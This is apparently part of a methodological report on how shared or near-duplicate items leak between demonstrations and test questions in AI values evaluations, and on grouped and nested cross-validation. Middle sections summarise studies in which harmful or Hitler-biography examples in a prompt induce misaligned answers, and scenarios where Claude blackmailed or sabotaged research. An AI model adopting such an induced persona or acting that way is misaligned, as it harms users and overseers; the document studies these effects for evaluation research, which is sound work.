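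The European survey's overlap in questions with the World Values Survey is well documented. The European Values Study's page on the *Joint EVS/WVS* says the two organizations agreed to cooperate from 2017 and included a "Common Core" of identical items in both questionnaires. Their joint data file has 231 variables, but not all of them are questions about values. Seo and colleagues used 211 questions from the European survey and don't report how many also appear in the World Values Survey. They held out a random 20% of the questions on each topic, so roughly 80% of any shared values questions should be among the 207 behind the portraits. Readers could work out the exact number from a table listed in GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* that matches each shared variable to its source in both surveys.

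The extent of overlap with the other five surveys is unknown, but one example in *ValuesRAG* suggests there is some. The example, from the American survey, asks whether premarital sex is wrong, and the World Values Survey asks whether sex before marriage can be justified. Unless the World Values Survey question was one of the 52 that the researchers set aside, the portraits in that prompt might reflect three people's answers to almost the same question.

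Even if a question recurs, the prompt wouldn't normally contain the test respondent's own answer, because the portraits describe other people and a single paragraph can't preserve all 207 answers. At most, the prompt would show what three similar people thought, which is useful evidence but far weaker than the label on an opposite claim. A possible exception is Armenia, one of ten countries that took part in both the European and the World Values Survey, where GESIS lists identical fieldwork dates for the two. If anyone answered both surveys, the system could retrieve that person's own portrait, though nothing indicates that this happened.

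The accuracies below are for GPT-4o mini. The middle column is the fairest comparison, because the *ValuesRAG* prompt also includes the respondent's background.

| Test survey | Question only | With respondent's background | With background and three portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 55.7% | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| United States | 60.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| China | 40.2% | 48.1% | 53.9% |
| India | 61.1% | 61.6% | 70.0% |
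| Latin America | 42.0% | 47.4% | 50.3% |
| Africa | 39.2% | 55.6% | 59.5% |
| Average | 49.7% | 57.6% | 62.0% |

The portraits added 4.3 points on average to the model's score with background facts. With Gemini 1.5 Flash they added 3.2 points, but accuracy on the Latin American survey fell slightly.

The European survey was designed to share questions with the World Values Survey, so it should have gained the most if recurring questions were behind the improvement. Its gain over the question-only prompt was the smallest of the six surveys for both GPT-4o mini (4.6 points) and Gemini (4.5 points), and its gain over the background-only prompt was below average for both models. This counts against the copying explanation, but not decisively, because the surveys differ in many other ways and the other five may contain more recurring questions than they seem to.

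Seo and colleagues also tested the 52 held-out questions on World Values Survey respondents, this time giving the model a portrait that summarized the respondent's own answers to 207 other questions. They selected the held-out questions at random within topics, so the portrait could easily have drawn on related questions, such as one about confidence in the police when the test item was about confidence in the courts. GPT-4o mini scored 61.8% with the question alone and 68.9% with the portrait, but the portrait was only 1.5 points better than just background facts such as age and country. For Gemini, that difference was 0.8 points. Summaries of strangers' answers would probably reveal less about any one question.

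*ValuesRAG* has a more obvious overlap in its few-shot baseline, which used five random examples from the test set itself. Some of these could show another respondent's answer to the question being tested. If examples were spread evenly over the questions, this would happen to about 14% of the probes in the Indian survey, which has 33 questions, and 2% in the European survey. The baseline still performed poorly, averaging 51.2% for GPT-4o mini, and did worse than the question-only prompt on both of those surveys. Any help from matching questions would have made *ValuesRAG*'s advantage over the baseline look smaller.

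### The four protocols side by side

The last column lists possible routes for leakage. No study has shown that any of them affected a score.

| Study | What the model does | Material in the prompt | How the researchers separated it from the test | Reported gain | What could still cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahbub and colleagues, GlobalOpinionQA | Judges claims about a country's most common answer | Labelled claims about the same country | Four folds balanced by country, with no statement about grouping by question | About 7 points over zero-shot | Another claim about the same question |
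| Adams and colleagues | Scores replies on each value, or chooses a reply directly | Five similar scenarios with scores or correct choices | By scenario, with no overlap | 0.4 to 1.9 points for scoring; −2.6 to +0.3 for direct choice | The same dilemma in different words |
| Chen and colleagues, *Spica* | Writes a reply that suits a group | Similar conversations with replies the group rated | By conversation, at random | 0.072 points on a five-point scale, not significant | Conversations about the same controversy or from the same participant |
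| Seo and colleagues, *ValuesRAG* | Predicts whether a respondent agrees or disagrees | Portraits of three people with similar backgrounds | By survey, with no reported check for recurring questions | 4.3 points over background facts and 12.2 over the question alone (GPT-4o mini) | Other people's summarized answers to the same question |

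## Tests whose questions are unrelated to the examples

A researcher can rule out near-duplicates by filling the prompt with examples about one subject and then asking about another. If the examples give medical advice and the test question asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, the prompt contains no answer for the model to copy, so any change in its answers must have a more general cause.

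### Harmful examples and harmless questions

The best-known experiments of this kind concern emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow subject starts giving harmful answers in others. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, tested whether bad answers in the prompt have the same effect without training. They gave models from four families (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen) a narrow set of harmful or false examples, then asked harmless questions on unrelated subjects.

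With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Misaligned answers appeared with as few as two examples. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and reasoning before answering did not reliably prevent misaligned answers.

Lookup can't explain these answers, because a bad answer to one question doesn't answer an unrelated one. A looser kind of imitation might explain them, if the model infers that the answers in this conversation are harmful and continues in the same way. Afonin and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which the model's safety objectives conflict with its tendency to follow the context. Telling models to put safety first lowered the rate of misaligned answers, and telling them to put the context first raised it. These results fit that explanation, but an instruction to follow the context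 might also encourage ordinary copying, so they don't show what the models had inferred from the examples.

The transfer was also far from complete. Even in the worst case, about three-quarters of the answers were not misaligned, and a rate of 1% is close to no effect.

### Facts about one person's life

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues used harmless examples. Their prompts contained questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, including his birthplace, daily habits and favourite music. No single answer, such as "I was born in Austria near the German border", identified him.

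The researchers then asked two sets of five questions, each 20 times in separate conversations, which gave 100 answers per set for each number of facts. The identity questions asked for the model's name, birth year, home town and parents' names. The alignment questions included what it would do as ruler of the world and what it would wish for. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the alignment answers from 0 to 100.

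With about six facts in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B gave Hitler's details in half of its identity answers, and with 15 it did so nearly every time. The identity questions are closely related to the facts, since a birthplace near the German border helps to identify the town, but the alignment questions are unrelated to them. Llama's alignment score fell as its identity answers changed. The post reports a drop from about 92 to about 53 in its summary, but a score of 20 to 30 with 32 facts in its detailed results. GPT-4.1's alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80, even though about 90% of its identity answers matched Hitler.

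Repeating five questions 20 times gives a precise score for those five but is weak evidence about others. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's average fell from about 91 to 74, a much smaller drop than on the original five. The Hitler facts had relatively little effect on answers to many of the added questions, especially those about AI and society. The measured transfer therefore depends heavily on which unrelated questions a researcher picks.

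The effect also depends on the examples. Three datasets, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, had changed models' behaviour through fine-tuning in earlier research, but they had essentially no effect in the prompt, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the facts have an effect only if they point to a coherent character that is already well represented in the model's training data. The values of Norwegians or of night nurses may not form such a character.

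Another experiment mixed the Hitler facts with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace", and put marker tags around the Hitler facts only. Identity questions with the same tags produced Hitler's details almost every time, while untagged questions produced answers closer to an ordinary assistant's. Moving the tags to the assistant answers reversed the result. The prompt held the same kinds of examples in each case, so the format of the question determined which examples the model followed. A values test that changes both the subject and the format of its questions could therefore miss something the model had learned.

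A long list of questions and answers, regardless of its content, might change a model's behaviour. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, checked this with 15 characters, ten of them historical figures. As controls, they used neutral facts of the same length and shuffled facts taken from other characters. They used a classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true, and did not compare alignment scores.

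For each character, Sturgeon and colleagues compared false statements the character would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for instance, would have believed that light waves travel through an invisible aether. With 32 biographical facts in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's truth scores fell less for the statements the character would have believed, for all 15 characters. Neither control reproduced the effect, so the content of the facts evidently mattered, and it affected statements well beyond the biography. But the facts changed the model's output much more than they changed what it represented as true.

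### Transfer of intended values

Both prompting experiments show broad transfer of bad behaviour, but neither was designed to teach a model desirable values. Good or ordinary values may not transfer as well. Most of the evidence on this comes from fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, so it may not fully apply to examples in a prompt.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give either unsafe advice or excessive flattery in one subject, then measured how often they did so in other subjects. The two rates were usually related by

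Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A larger slope β means more transfer. Flattery carried over almost one for one. Unsafe advice generally carried over less. When the training was on extreme sports and the test on medicine, β was between 0.39 and 0.66 for four models and 0.16 for the fifth. With a slope of 0.5, a rise from 50% to 84% in the training subject might accompany a rise from 16% to 31% in the other. If two bad habits differ this much, neither is a good guide to how well fairness or loyalty would transfer.

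It is also hard to predict which values a model will treat as related. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values one at a time and measured the effect of each on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value was a much better predictor (0.45). Training on one value may therefore affect another even when their descriptions look unrelated.

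Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used a test closer to an ordinary values test in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten basic values, such as security, achievement and conformity, and had three models rate each statement from 1 to 6. They then trained the models to rate statements about one chosen value as 1 and keep their other ratings unchanged. Ratings of statements about that value not seen in training fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average.

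Nie and colleagues also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In one example, someone refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to financial security should be more likely to blame the person who refused. The researchers measured the shift in probability towards the expected verdict, minus any shift towards the opposite verdict, plus half of any shift towards the remaining option.

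| Model | Training to lower a value | Training to raise a value |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.3 | 2.1 |

All the average shifts were in the intended direction, so some of what the models learned from survey ratings affected their moral judgements about unfamiliar situations. Raising a value had much less effect than lowering one. Nie and colleagues point out that the models already rated most values highly, which left little room to raise them. A developer who wants to strengthen a value may face the same limit.

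Conformity didn't transfer. Its survey ratings fell as intended, but the verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. Most of the conformity statements were about following rules and showing restraint. Rewording them to describe actions moved the verdicts 2 to 4 points in the right direction. Rewording the statements for three other values from actions to restraint reduced those values' transfer in every model.

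### Questionnaires and other tests

A model trained on material from one survey may do well on questionnaires but badly on other kinds of tests. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *CAReDiO*, argue that this happened with three earlier methods for training models on a country's culture. All three drew on the World Values Survey. CultureLLM started from 50 of the survey's questions with real answers and generated reworded versions, CulturePark had language models discuss the survey's topics, and CultureSPA generated new questions in the survey's style.

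Yao and colleagues compared these methods with their own, which had a language model write questions and answers and then selected those most typical of a culture and most distinctive to it. To reduce overlap, they removed the World Values Survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA and kept only those from the Global Attitudes surveys. They also added two tests that aren't opinion questionnaires, CulturalBench and PRISM. CulturalBench tests knowledge of customs, and its hard version counts an item as correct only if the model judges four statements correctly as true or false. For PRISM, the model writes answers to people's questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rates them from 1 to 5.

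The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B. The role-play baseline has no extra training, only an instruction to answer as a chatbot that knows the country's culture well.

| Method | World Values Survey | GlobalOpinionQA, reduced | CulturalBench, hard | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 65.0 | 55.8 | 36.7 | 3.36 |
| CultureLLM | 65.5 | 57.1 | 34.8 | 3.12 |
| CulturePark | 57.8 | 56.5 | 34.4 | 3.11 |
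| CultureSPA | 62.0 | 52.8 | 36.3 | 3.11 |
| *CAReDiO* | 65.3 | 56.2 | 40.2 | 3.87 |

As Yao and colleagues say, the three earlier methods did worse than role-play on CulturalBench and PRISM. But there is little support for the other half of their argument, that these methods do well on the World Values Survey itself, since only CultureLLM beat role-play there, by half a point. The researchers also tested Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. Across all three models, the earlier methods beat role-play in two of nine comparisons on the World Values Survey and seven of nine on the reduced GlobalOpinionQA.

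The advantage was greater on a different set of surveys than on the survey that supplied any repeated questions. If repetition had been raising the scores, the opposite should have happened, so the result suggests that the models had learned something about opinion questionnaires in general. However, the Global Attitudes surveys may ask some of the same things, and *ValuesRAG* has the same problem.

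The switch from questionnaires to other tests changed the format as well as the questions. PRISM requires written answers, and the training texts of the three earlier methods were on average only a quarter to a third as long as *CAReDiO*'s. Training on short texts could easily make a model's answers less detailed and lower its ratings, even without leakage. CulturalBench mostly tests factual knowledge, which a model wouldn't learn from a survey of opinions.

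*CAReDiO* may not be completely separate from the survey either. Yao and colleagues used the survey's demographic data but none of its questions or answers. But their list of topics included the survey's headings, and they asked the language model for some questions in the survey's style. The model could have reproduced a few of the survey's questions from memory.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a training study at Anthropic, gives clearer evidence that a good score on familiar situations can overstate what a model has learned. The study measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in invented scenarios, for example by blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. Training on about 30 million tokens (word fragments) of scenarios much like the test cut the rate from 22% to about 3% when the answers explained the ethical reasoning. Training on only 3 million tokens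 of very different conversations, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, lowered the rate as much and led to better results on a broader assessment.

The test alone would not have shown which training generalized better. But the two datasets differed in more than their resemblance to the test. Claude had rewritten the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, and without that step the rate was 19%.

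The benefit of training can also fade as questions become less like the training material. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well and another on the same number about systems behaving badly. The first copy gave clearly better answers to the questions used as starting points for the documents. The gap was smaller on questions from a textbook. The copies did not differ consistently in realistic conversations, and their average scores as agents were about the same.

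### Holding out whole topics

Changing only the topic avoids some of the problems with *CAReDiO*'s comparison, because the questions can keep the same format. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match the spread of Americans' answers to survey questions. If 54% of people chose the first option, the model should give it a probability of 54%. Jo measured the error as a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability the model puts on the wrong options and how far those are from the right ones.

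The first experiment used a row-level split of the 1,506 questions in OpinionQA, with 70% for training, 15% for choosing the best version and 15% for testing. The average distance was 0.22 before training. Afterwards it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions. Surveys often ask a series of questions with the same wording and answer options, so some test questions may have come from the same series as training questions.

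For the second experiment, Jo collected more questions from the same survey series and sorted them into eight topics: COVID, the environment, gender, politics, religion, technology, the culture around technology, and trust in institutions. Jo trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. The distance fell for every pair of topics except one. It fell most for trust after training on COVID or politics, and for the culture around technology after training on technology.

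Training on one topic helped with others, but the model may not have learned how opinions fit together. The topics overlap, as Jo acknowledges, and some questions about religion also concern politics or gender. The model may also have learned to spread its probability across the options more as people do. In the first experiment, adjusting the evenness of the model's probabilities in the same way for every question reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.17, which is more than half of the improvement from training. This adjustment contains no information about any particular opinion. Jo compared the results for separate topics only with the unadjusted model, so the same effect could account for much of the improvement there.

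### Why transfer doesn't reveal the lookup share

Demonstrations may raise a model's score more on a values test than on unrelated questions. As with exposed and unexposed probes, the difference between the two gains doesn't measure lookup. The model may have learned something real about how a group judges honesty at work that doesn't help it answer questions about religion. Or it may have failed to apply what it learned because the unrelated questions had a different format. The conformity result shows how much such details matter, since just rewording the training statements produced transfer where there had been none.

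A larger gain on unrelated questions wouldn't rule out lookup in the original test either, because a model can generalize and copy at the same time. In the Hitler experiment, the same facts helped a model name a birthplace and changed what it said it would do as ruler of the world. Even if the demonstrations raised both scores equally, some of the gain on the original test could still have come from siblings, since general learning might have helped less there.

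Calculating the lookup share still requires rerunning the original probes without their siblings, and a score on different questions can't replace that run. But a gain on unrelated questions shows that the demonstrations did more than supply answers to copy, if neutral examples in the same format don't produce the same gain.

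## Grouped cross-validation and its effect on scores

Cross-validation lets a researcher use every item in a dataset as both a probe and a demonstration, though never in the same run. The grouped version also keeps siblings in the same fold, so a probe's siblings can't appear in its prompt. The difference between the ordinary and grouped scores on the same dataset is an estimate of how much the siblings contributed to the ordinary score.

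### Ordinary and grouped folds

The earlier row-level split was ordinary k-fold cross-validation, where k is the number of folds. It randomly divided 800 items (200 scenarios with four variants each) into five folds of 160. Each fold serves as the test set once while the system learns from the others, and the researcher averages the results over all the items. In a few-shot test, the model doesn't train on the other folds but draws its demonstrations from them.

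These folds ignore which items are siblings, so about 99% of the probes have at least one sibling in the pool. Grouped cross-validation prevents this in four steps:

1. Link every pair of items that share a scenario, character, question or template. (Which of these to use depends on the claim.)
2. Treat each connected set as one group. If A has a link to B and B has a link to C, all three belong together, even if A and C have nothing in common.
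3. Assign whole groups to folds at random, keeping the folds about the same size.
4. Test the items in each fold with demonstrations from the other folds only.

Grouping the 800 items by scenario gives 200 groups of four, and each fold receives 40 complete groups. Each fold is still tested with 160 probes and a pool of 640 items, but no probe shares a scenario with any item in the pool.

Both versions test each item exactly once, so the row-level score can serve as S₁ in the lookup-share formula and the grouped score as S₂. The comparison is less exact than replacing the siblings one by one, because the other demonstrations also change. Repeating both versions with several random divisions reduces that noise, but the pools still differ slightly in coverage, with 160 scenarios in the grouped pool and nearly all 200 in the row-level pool.

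Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, illustrate grouped cross-validation with an invented medical dataset of 30 people and 20 short recordings of brain activity from each. A row-level split gives an accuracy of 97.0%, and holding out one person at a time gives 71.0%. They made up these figures for teaching, so the 26-point gap isn't evidence of the effect's usual size.

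Some language model studies already group their data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes classifiers that detect social judgements in a model's internal activity as it processes short stories. The stories come in eight types, such as company and laboratory stories, and each fold holds out every template and variant of one type. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that siblings on both sides of a random split had inflated earlier results on the same model. The new version splits the data by question and checks the split in code.

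A researcher may also want each fold to contain a similar mix of verdicts or countries. Baygin and colleagues recommend keeping the groups whole and balancing the folds only as far as that allows. The two aims can be compatible, as in Mahbub and colleagues' test, where assigning whole questions to folds within each country would keep the groups whole and balance the countries.

Grouping doesn't prevent every kind of leakage. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, simulated 40 people with three measurements each and kept each person's measurements in one fold. The score was an AUC, the probability that a program ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The measurements were mostly noise, and the AUC was 0.54. Korkmaz then added a column with the share of each person's measurements labelled positive, calculated from the whole dataset. With the same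 folds, the AUC rose to 0.92. A values test would have this fault if the researcher wrote in the prompt that a group usually approves of Amira, having worked that out from all the verdicts, including those on the probes.

### Groups from recorded identifiers

The people who write a dataset normally know which items are siblings. If they store a scenario, character and template identifier with each item, anyone can build the groups later by matching them. Here are five items based on the earlier examples:

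| Item | Scenario | Character | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira reports the overdose | 1 | Amira | Overdose |
| The same story told to "you" | 1 | None | Overdose |
| Amira reports the stolen dressings | 2 | Amira | Theft |
| Joel reports his sister's overdose error | 3 | Joel | Overdose |
| Joel breaks a promise to a friend | 4 | Joel | Promise |

Linking stories by scenario alone gives four groups, and linking them by template alone gives three. Linking by all three identifiers puts every story in one group. For example, the broken-promise story is linked to the stolen-dressings story through two others. Joel appears in both the broken-promise story and an overdose story. The overdose story shares its template with a story about Amira, who also reports the theft of the dressings.

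Comparing the texts is a poor substitute for these records. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a collection of invented patient messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. A program made 330,000 rows from 165 sentences by adding different greetings, dates and closing lines. One sentence about a fever and rash produced 446 rows. The same complaint also appears in the third person, as a relative might report it, with no opening words and few words overall in common with the original. A rule based on similar wording would miss that the two versions describe the same complaint, but a recorded identifier for the complaint would reveal it.

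Researchers also have to read the records. In an earlier version of Bayizere's data, a field in one file showed that every row in one evaluation set used phrases that were also in the training set, but nobody looked at that field until much later.

The leakage rate alone is enough to reveal this kind of failure. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of photographs for sorting discarded data-centre hardware, reports it as the share of test images that have a member of their group in the training set, which is 75% for a random split and zero for the grouped one. The equivalent for a values test is the share of probes with a sibling in the demonstration pool. This is an upper limit on the exposure rate, because a prompt contains only part of the pool.

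### Groups from text similarity

Many older collections have no identifiers, so a researcher has to find related items by comparing their texts. The simplest method looks for long sequences of words that two items share. It finds copies but misses most paraphrases. The two versions of Amira's story, for example, have the same facts but hardly any phrases in common. ELI5 is a set of questions and answers whose creators used a method based on shared words to keep the training and test questions apart. Even so, 81% of the test questions were paraphrases of training questions, according to *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval* (Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues, 2022).

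Text embeddings, the vectors used for similarity retrieval, catch more of these cases. The researcher computes the cosine similarity of two items' vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, and links the items if it is above a chosen threshold.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had already applied the usual filters for copied test questions. They embedded 1% of the base training data and all of the fine-tuning data, then looked for close matches to two sets of programming problems. A language model judged whether each match was equivalent to the test problem, and the researchers checked 190 judgements by hand.

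Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one equivalent among its 100 closest matches, as did 75.9% of the harder problems from the competition site CodeForces. When the researchers checked only the closest match, the CodeForces figure fell to 28.4%, so that check alone would have missed most of the duplicates. But close matches were often not duplicates. For a set of logic puzzles, most of the close matches that weren't copies or paraphrases were easier puzzles of the same kind.

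The threshold therefore needs checking against human judgement. Fröbe and colleagues looked in a huge collection of web searches for near-duplicates of the queries in a standard test of search engines. One person labelled 100 pairs with similarities above 0.8. The lowest threshold at which 90% of the pairs were true near-duplicates was 0.91. Two people then reviewed 827 of the pairs above that threshold and confirmed 721 as near-duplicates.

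Fröbe and colleagues needed a high threshold because they wanted a reliable set of duplicates for their experiments. A lower threshold probably suits a grouped split better, because a missed link can put a near-duplicate of a test item in the prompt, while a false link does little harm, since it only keeps two unrelated items on the same side of the split. A researcher could label a sample of pairs from each similarity range and lower the threshold until few true near-duplicates remain below it.

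The grouping should not depend on the verdicts. Schröder and colleagues' two stories about an elder's beard belong in the same group despite their very different ratings, because either one could affect the model's answer to the other.

### False alarms from shared templates

Repeated wording can also make unrelated items look like duplicates. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark in training. Their preferred method prompts the model to write out a question's answer options and flags the question if the model reproduces even one closely enough.

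Hidayat and colleagues applied the detection method to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The subject with the most flagged questions was moral scenarios, in which a model judges whether the narrators of two short stories did something wrong. These questions all offer the same options, such as "Not wrong, Wrong", so a model that has learned the pattern can write out the options for a question it has never seen. Hidayat and colleagues attribute the method's high rate of false alarms on this subject to the repeated options.

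Their method looks for leakage from training data, but a similarity search on a values dataset could fail in the same way. If every item ends with "Would most people in Norway approve? Answer yes or no", two short stories about different things may have very similar embeddings. Removing the fixed instructions and answer options before computing the embeddings should prevent most of these errors. The researcher should keep the template's story text, since a story with only the names changed is a real sibling.

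### Chains that merge everything

Even a few false links can ruin a grouped split, because all items connected through a chain of links go into the same group. *Critical Mass* (2026) gives an example from chemistry, where researchers try to keep similar molecules on the same side of a split. Linking molecules up to 10 units apart on a scale of structural difference put 95.5% of the collection in one group, which made it impossible to split the data into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test. With a limit of 5 units, the largest group held 26.5% and the split became possible. But molecules between 5 and 10 units apart, which may differ by only one substitution on a ring, could then be on opposite sides.

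Combining two reasonable kinds of link can also merge most of a dataset into one group. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, examined six collections of instructions. In Doc2Dial, which contains documents about government services, linking passages with nearly identical text put 1.31% of the passages in the largest group, and linking passages from the same document put 1.56% there. With both kinds of link, the largest group held 98.80%, because passages repeated in several documents joined those documents together. The largest group reached 41.64% in a collection of repair guides and stayed between 1.5% and 14% in the other four collections, so a researcher can't know whether the groups will merge without building them.

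There are several ways to break up an oversized group:

- **Limit the group size.** *Multifile Partitioning for Record Linkage and Duplicate Detection* (2021), on matching records of the same person across databases, recommends the loosest threshold that keeps the largest connected set below a chosen size, such as 50 records. The purpose there is to save computation. In a values test, a limit chosen for convenience could separate true siblings.
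- **Group around a central item.** *E-Waste-Bench* compares new images only with the first image in each group, so a group can't grow through a chain. But two similar images may still fall into different groups if only one of them is close enough to a central image. The reported leakage rate of zero doesn't count such pairs.
- **Cut the group and remove the remaining links.** *Refnd* (2026) describes dividing a large connected set into densely linked communities, then dropping any training item that still has a link to a test item.

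Dropping items to remove the remaining links seems best suited to few-shot tests, because a demonstration pool of several hundred items can lose a few dozen without much harm. Dropping items can weaken a model that needs a lot of training data.

### When scenarios and characters cross

Some datasets combine every scenario with every character. With 20 scenarios and 20 characters, there are 400 items, and each shares its scenario with 19 others and its character with another 19. Linking items that share either one puts all 400 in a single group.

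The solution is to divide the scenarios and the characters separately. The researcher puts the 20 scenarios into five folds of four, does the same with the characters, and picks one fold of each for the test. That divides the items into four blocks:

| | 4 test characters | 16 other characters |
|---|---|---|
| **4 test scenarios** | 16 probes | 64 unused |
| **16 other scenarios** | 64 unused | 256 in the pool |

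The 128 unused items can't be demonstrations because each shares a scenario or a character with some of the probes. They can't be probes in this round either, because each also shares a scenario or a character with items in the demonstration pool. Running all 25 combinations of a scenario fold and a character fold tests each of the 400 items once.

Each additional attribute increases the share of items left unused. If the dataset also crossed every item with 20 templates in five folds, there would be 125 rounds. Each would test 0.8% of the items, use 51.2% as the pool and leave 48% unused. A researcher with no settings to tune can avoid most of this waste by choosing a separate pool for each probe. In the 400-item dataset, excluding only items that share the probe's scenario or character leaves a pool of 19 × 19 = 361.

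### Choosing prompts and settings

Researchers usually try several instructions, numbers of demonstrations or retrieval methods. If they report the score of whichever setup did best on the probes, that score overstates performance, even if no prompt contains a sibling, because the setup may have done best on those probes partly by chance.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this effect on 2,047 tabular datasets, such as medical or financial records. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised the average AUC by 0.040 compared with picking one at random. Roth estimates that luck accounted for roughly 90% of this gain on a dataset of typical size, about 1,900 rows. On the larger datasets, most of the gain came from choosing configurations that really were better.

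Nested cross-validation separates the choice from the final test by placing a smaller cross-validation inside each round. For the 800-item dataset with scenario groups, it works as follows:

1. Set aside one outer fold of 40 scenarios (160 items).
2. Divide the other 160 scenarios into four inner folds of 40.
3. Score every candidate setting on each inner fold, with demonstrations from the other three.
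4. Choose the setting with the best average score and run it once on the outer fold, with demonstrations from all 160 remaining scenarios.
5. Repeat for the other outer folds and combine the results of the outer tests.

The chosen setting may differ between outer folds, so the final score measures the whole procedure, including the choice of setting. With ten candidate settings, the inner tests require 5 × 640 × 10 = 32,000 model answers and the outer tests require 800.

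Baygin and colleagues point out that the inner folds must also keep each group together. If the researcher divides the inner items at random, any setting that makes good use of siblings will score higher on the inner folds. Similarity retrieval might score best there because it finds the reworded version of each story, but it would find no such version on the outer fold. No sibling would leak into the final score, but that score could understate how much demonstrations can help, because the researcher had chosen a setting suited to copying.

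### How much independent evidence the items provide

Siblings tend to be easy or hard together, so 800 related items provide less information than 800 unrelated ones. Baygin and colleagues give a formula for the effective sample size when groups are about equal:

N_eff ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size is N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of items, m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. For 800 items in groups of four with a correlation of 0.6, this is 800 / (1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 286. At an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is then about 5.3 points, compared with 3.2 if all 800 items were independent. If the items came from 40 scenarios with 20 variants each and the same correlation, the effective size would be only about 65.

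An alignment gain is the difference between two scores on the same probes, so the relevant correlation is between sibling probes' changes in score. This correlation may be lower than the one between their scores, and a researcher can estimate it from the results.

Adding more variants of the same scenarios improves a score's precision less and less. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used 100 templates for arithmetic problems, with 20 versions of each. The standard error of a model's score in one language was still 2.29 points, and halving it would have taken about 400 templates. Ten templates were enough to compare models, since their ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking. In an extreme case that Bayizere describes, an evaluation set had 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. The software that decides whether a model passes counts distinct sentences, and it returned no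 verdict.

The most direct way to account for related items is to resample by group. For the 800-item dataset, the researcher draws 200 scenarios at random with replacement, including all four variants each time a scenario is drawn. The researcher then calculates the alignment gain for this sample and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* resamples by question and uses the same resamples for both methods in a comparison, which makes the difference between them less noisy.

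The spread of the scores from the five folds is not a reliable alternative, because any two folds share most of their demonstration pool. In Roth's datasets, the usual 95% intervals based on fold scores contained the true value only 55% of the time. Wider intervals, which used the standard deviation of the fold scores without dividing it by the square root of the number of folds, contained it about 87% of the time.

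Crossed data require an allowance for both attributes. Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, trained a model to predict the movements of a small drone and tested it on 26 recorded flights with 20 random starting points for training. That produced 520 results, but only 26 flights and 20 training runs. The same approach gives the standard error for the 400 values items as

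SE = √(σ²_scenario/20 + σ²_character/20 + σ²_rest/400)

where each σ² is the variance from that source. More items with the same scenarios and characters would reduce only the last term. In Shulman's study, replacing a quarter of the training data with extracts from the test flights cut the prediction error by 12.1%. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 7.4 centimetres to an increase of 0.1, so the result failed the test that Shulman had set in advance.

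### Changes in score in other fields

Roth also copied test rows, with their labels, into the training data. With 10% duplication, AUC rose by 0.013 to 0.026 for models flexible enough to memorize individual rows. The effect was most consistent for decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, and weakest for a simple method that summarizes each class by its averages. Roth could compare random folds with grouped ones on only one dataset, about ad clicks, because most public datasets don't include the identifiers needed to form groups. Random folds gave an AUC 0.01 higher than grouped folds.

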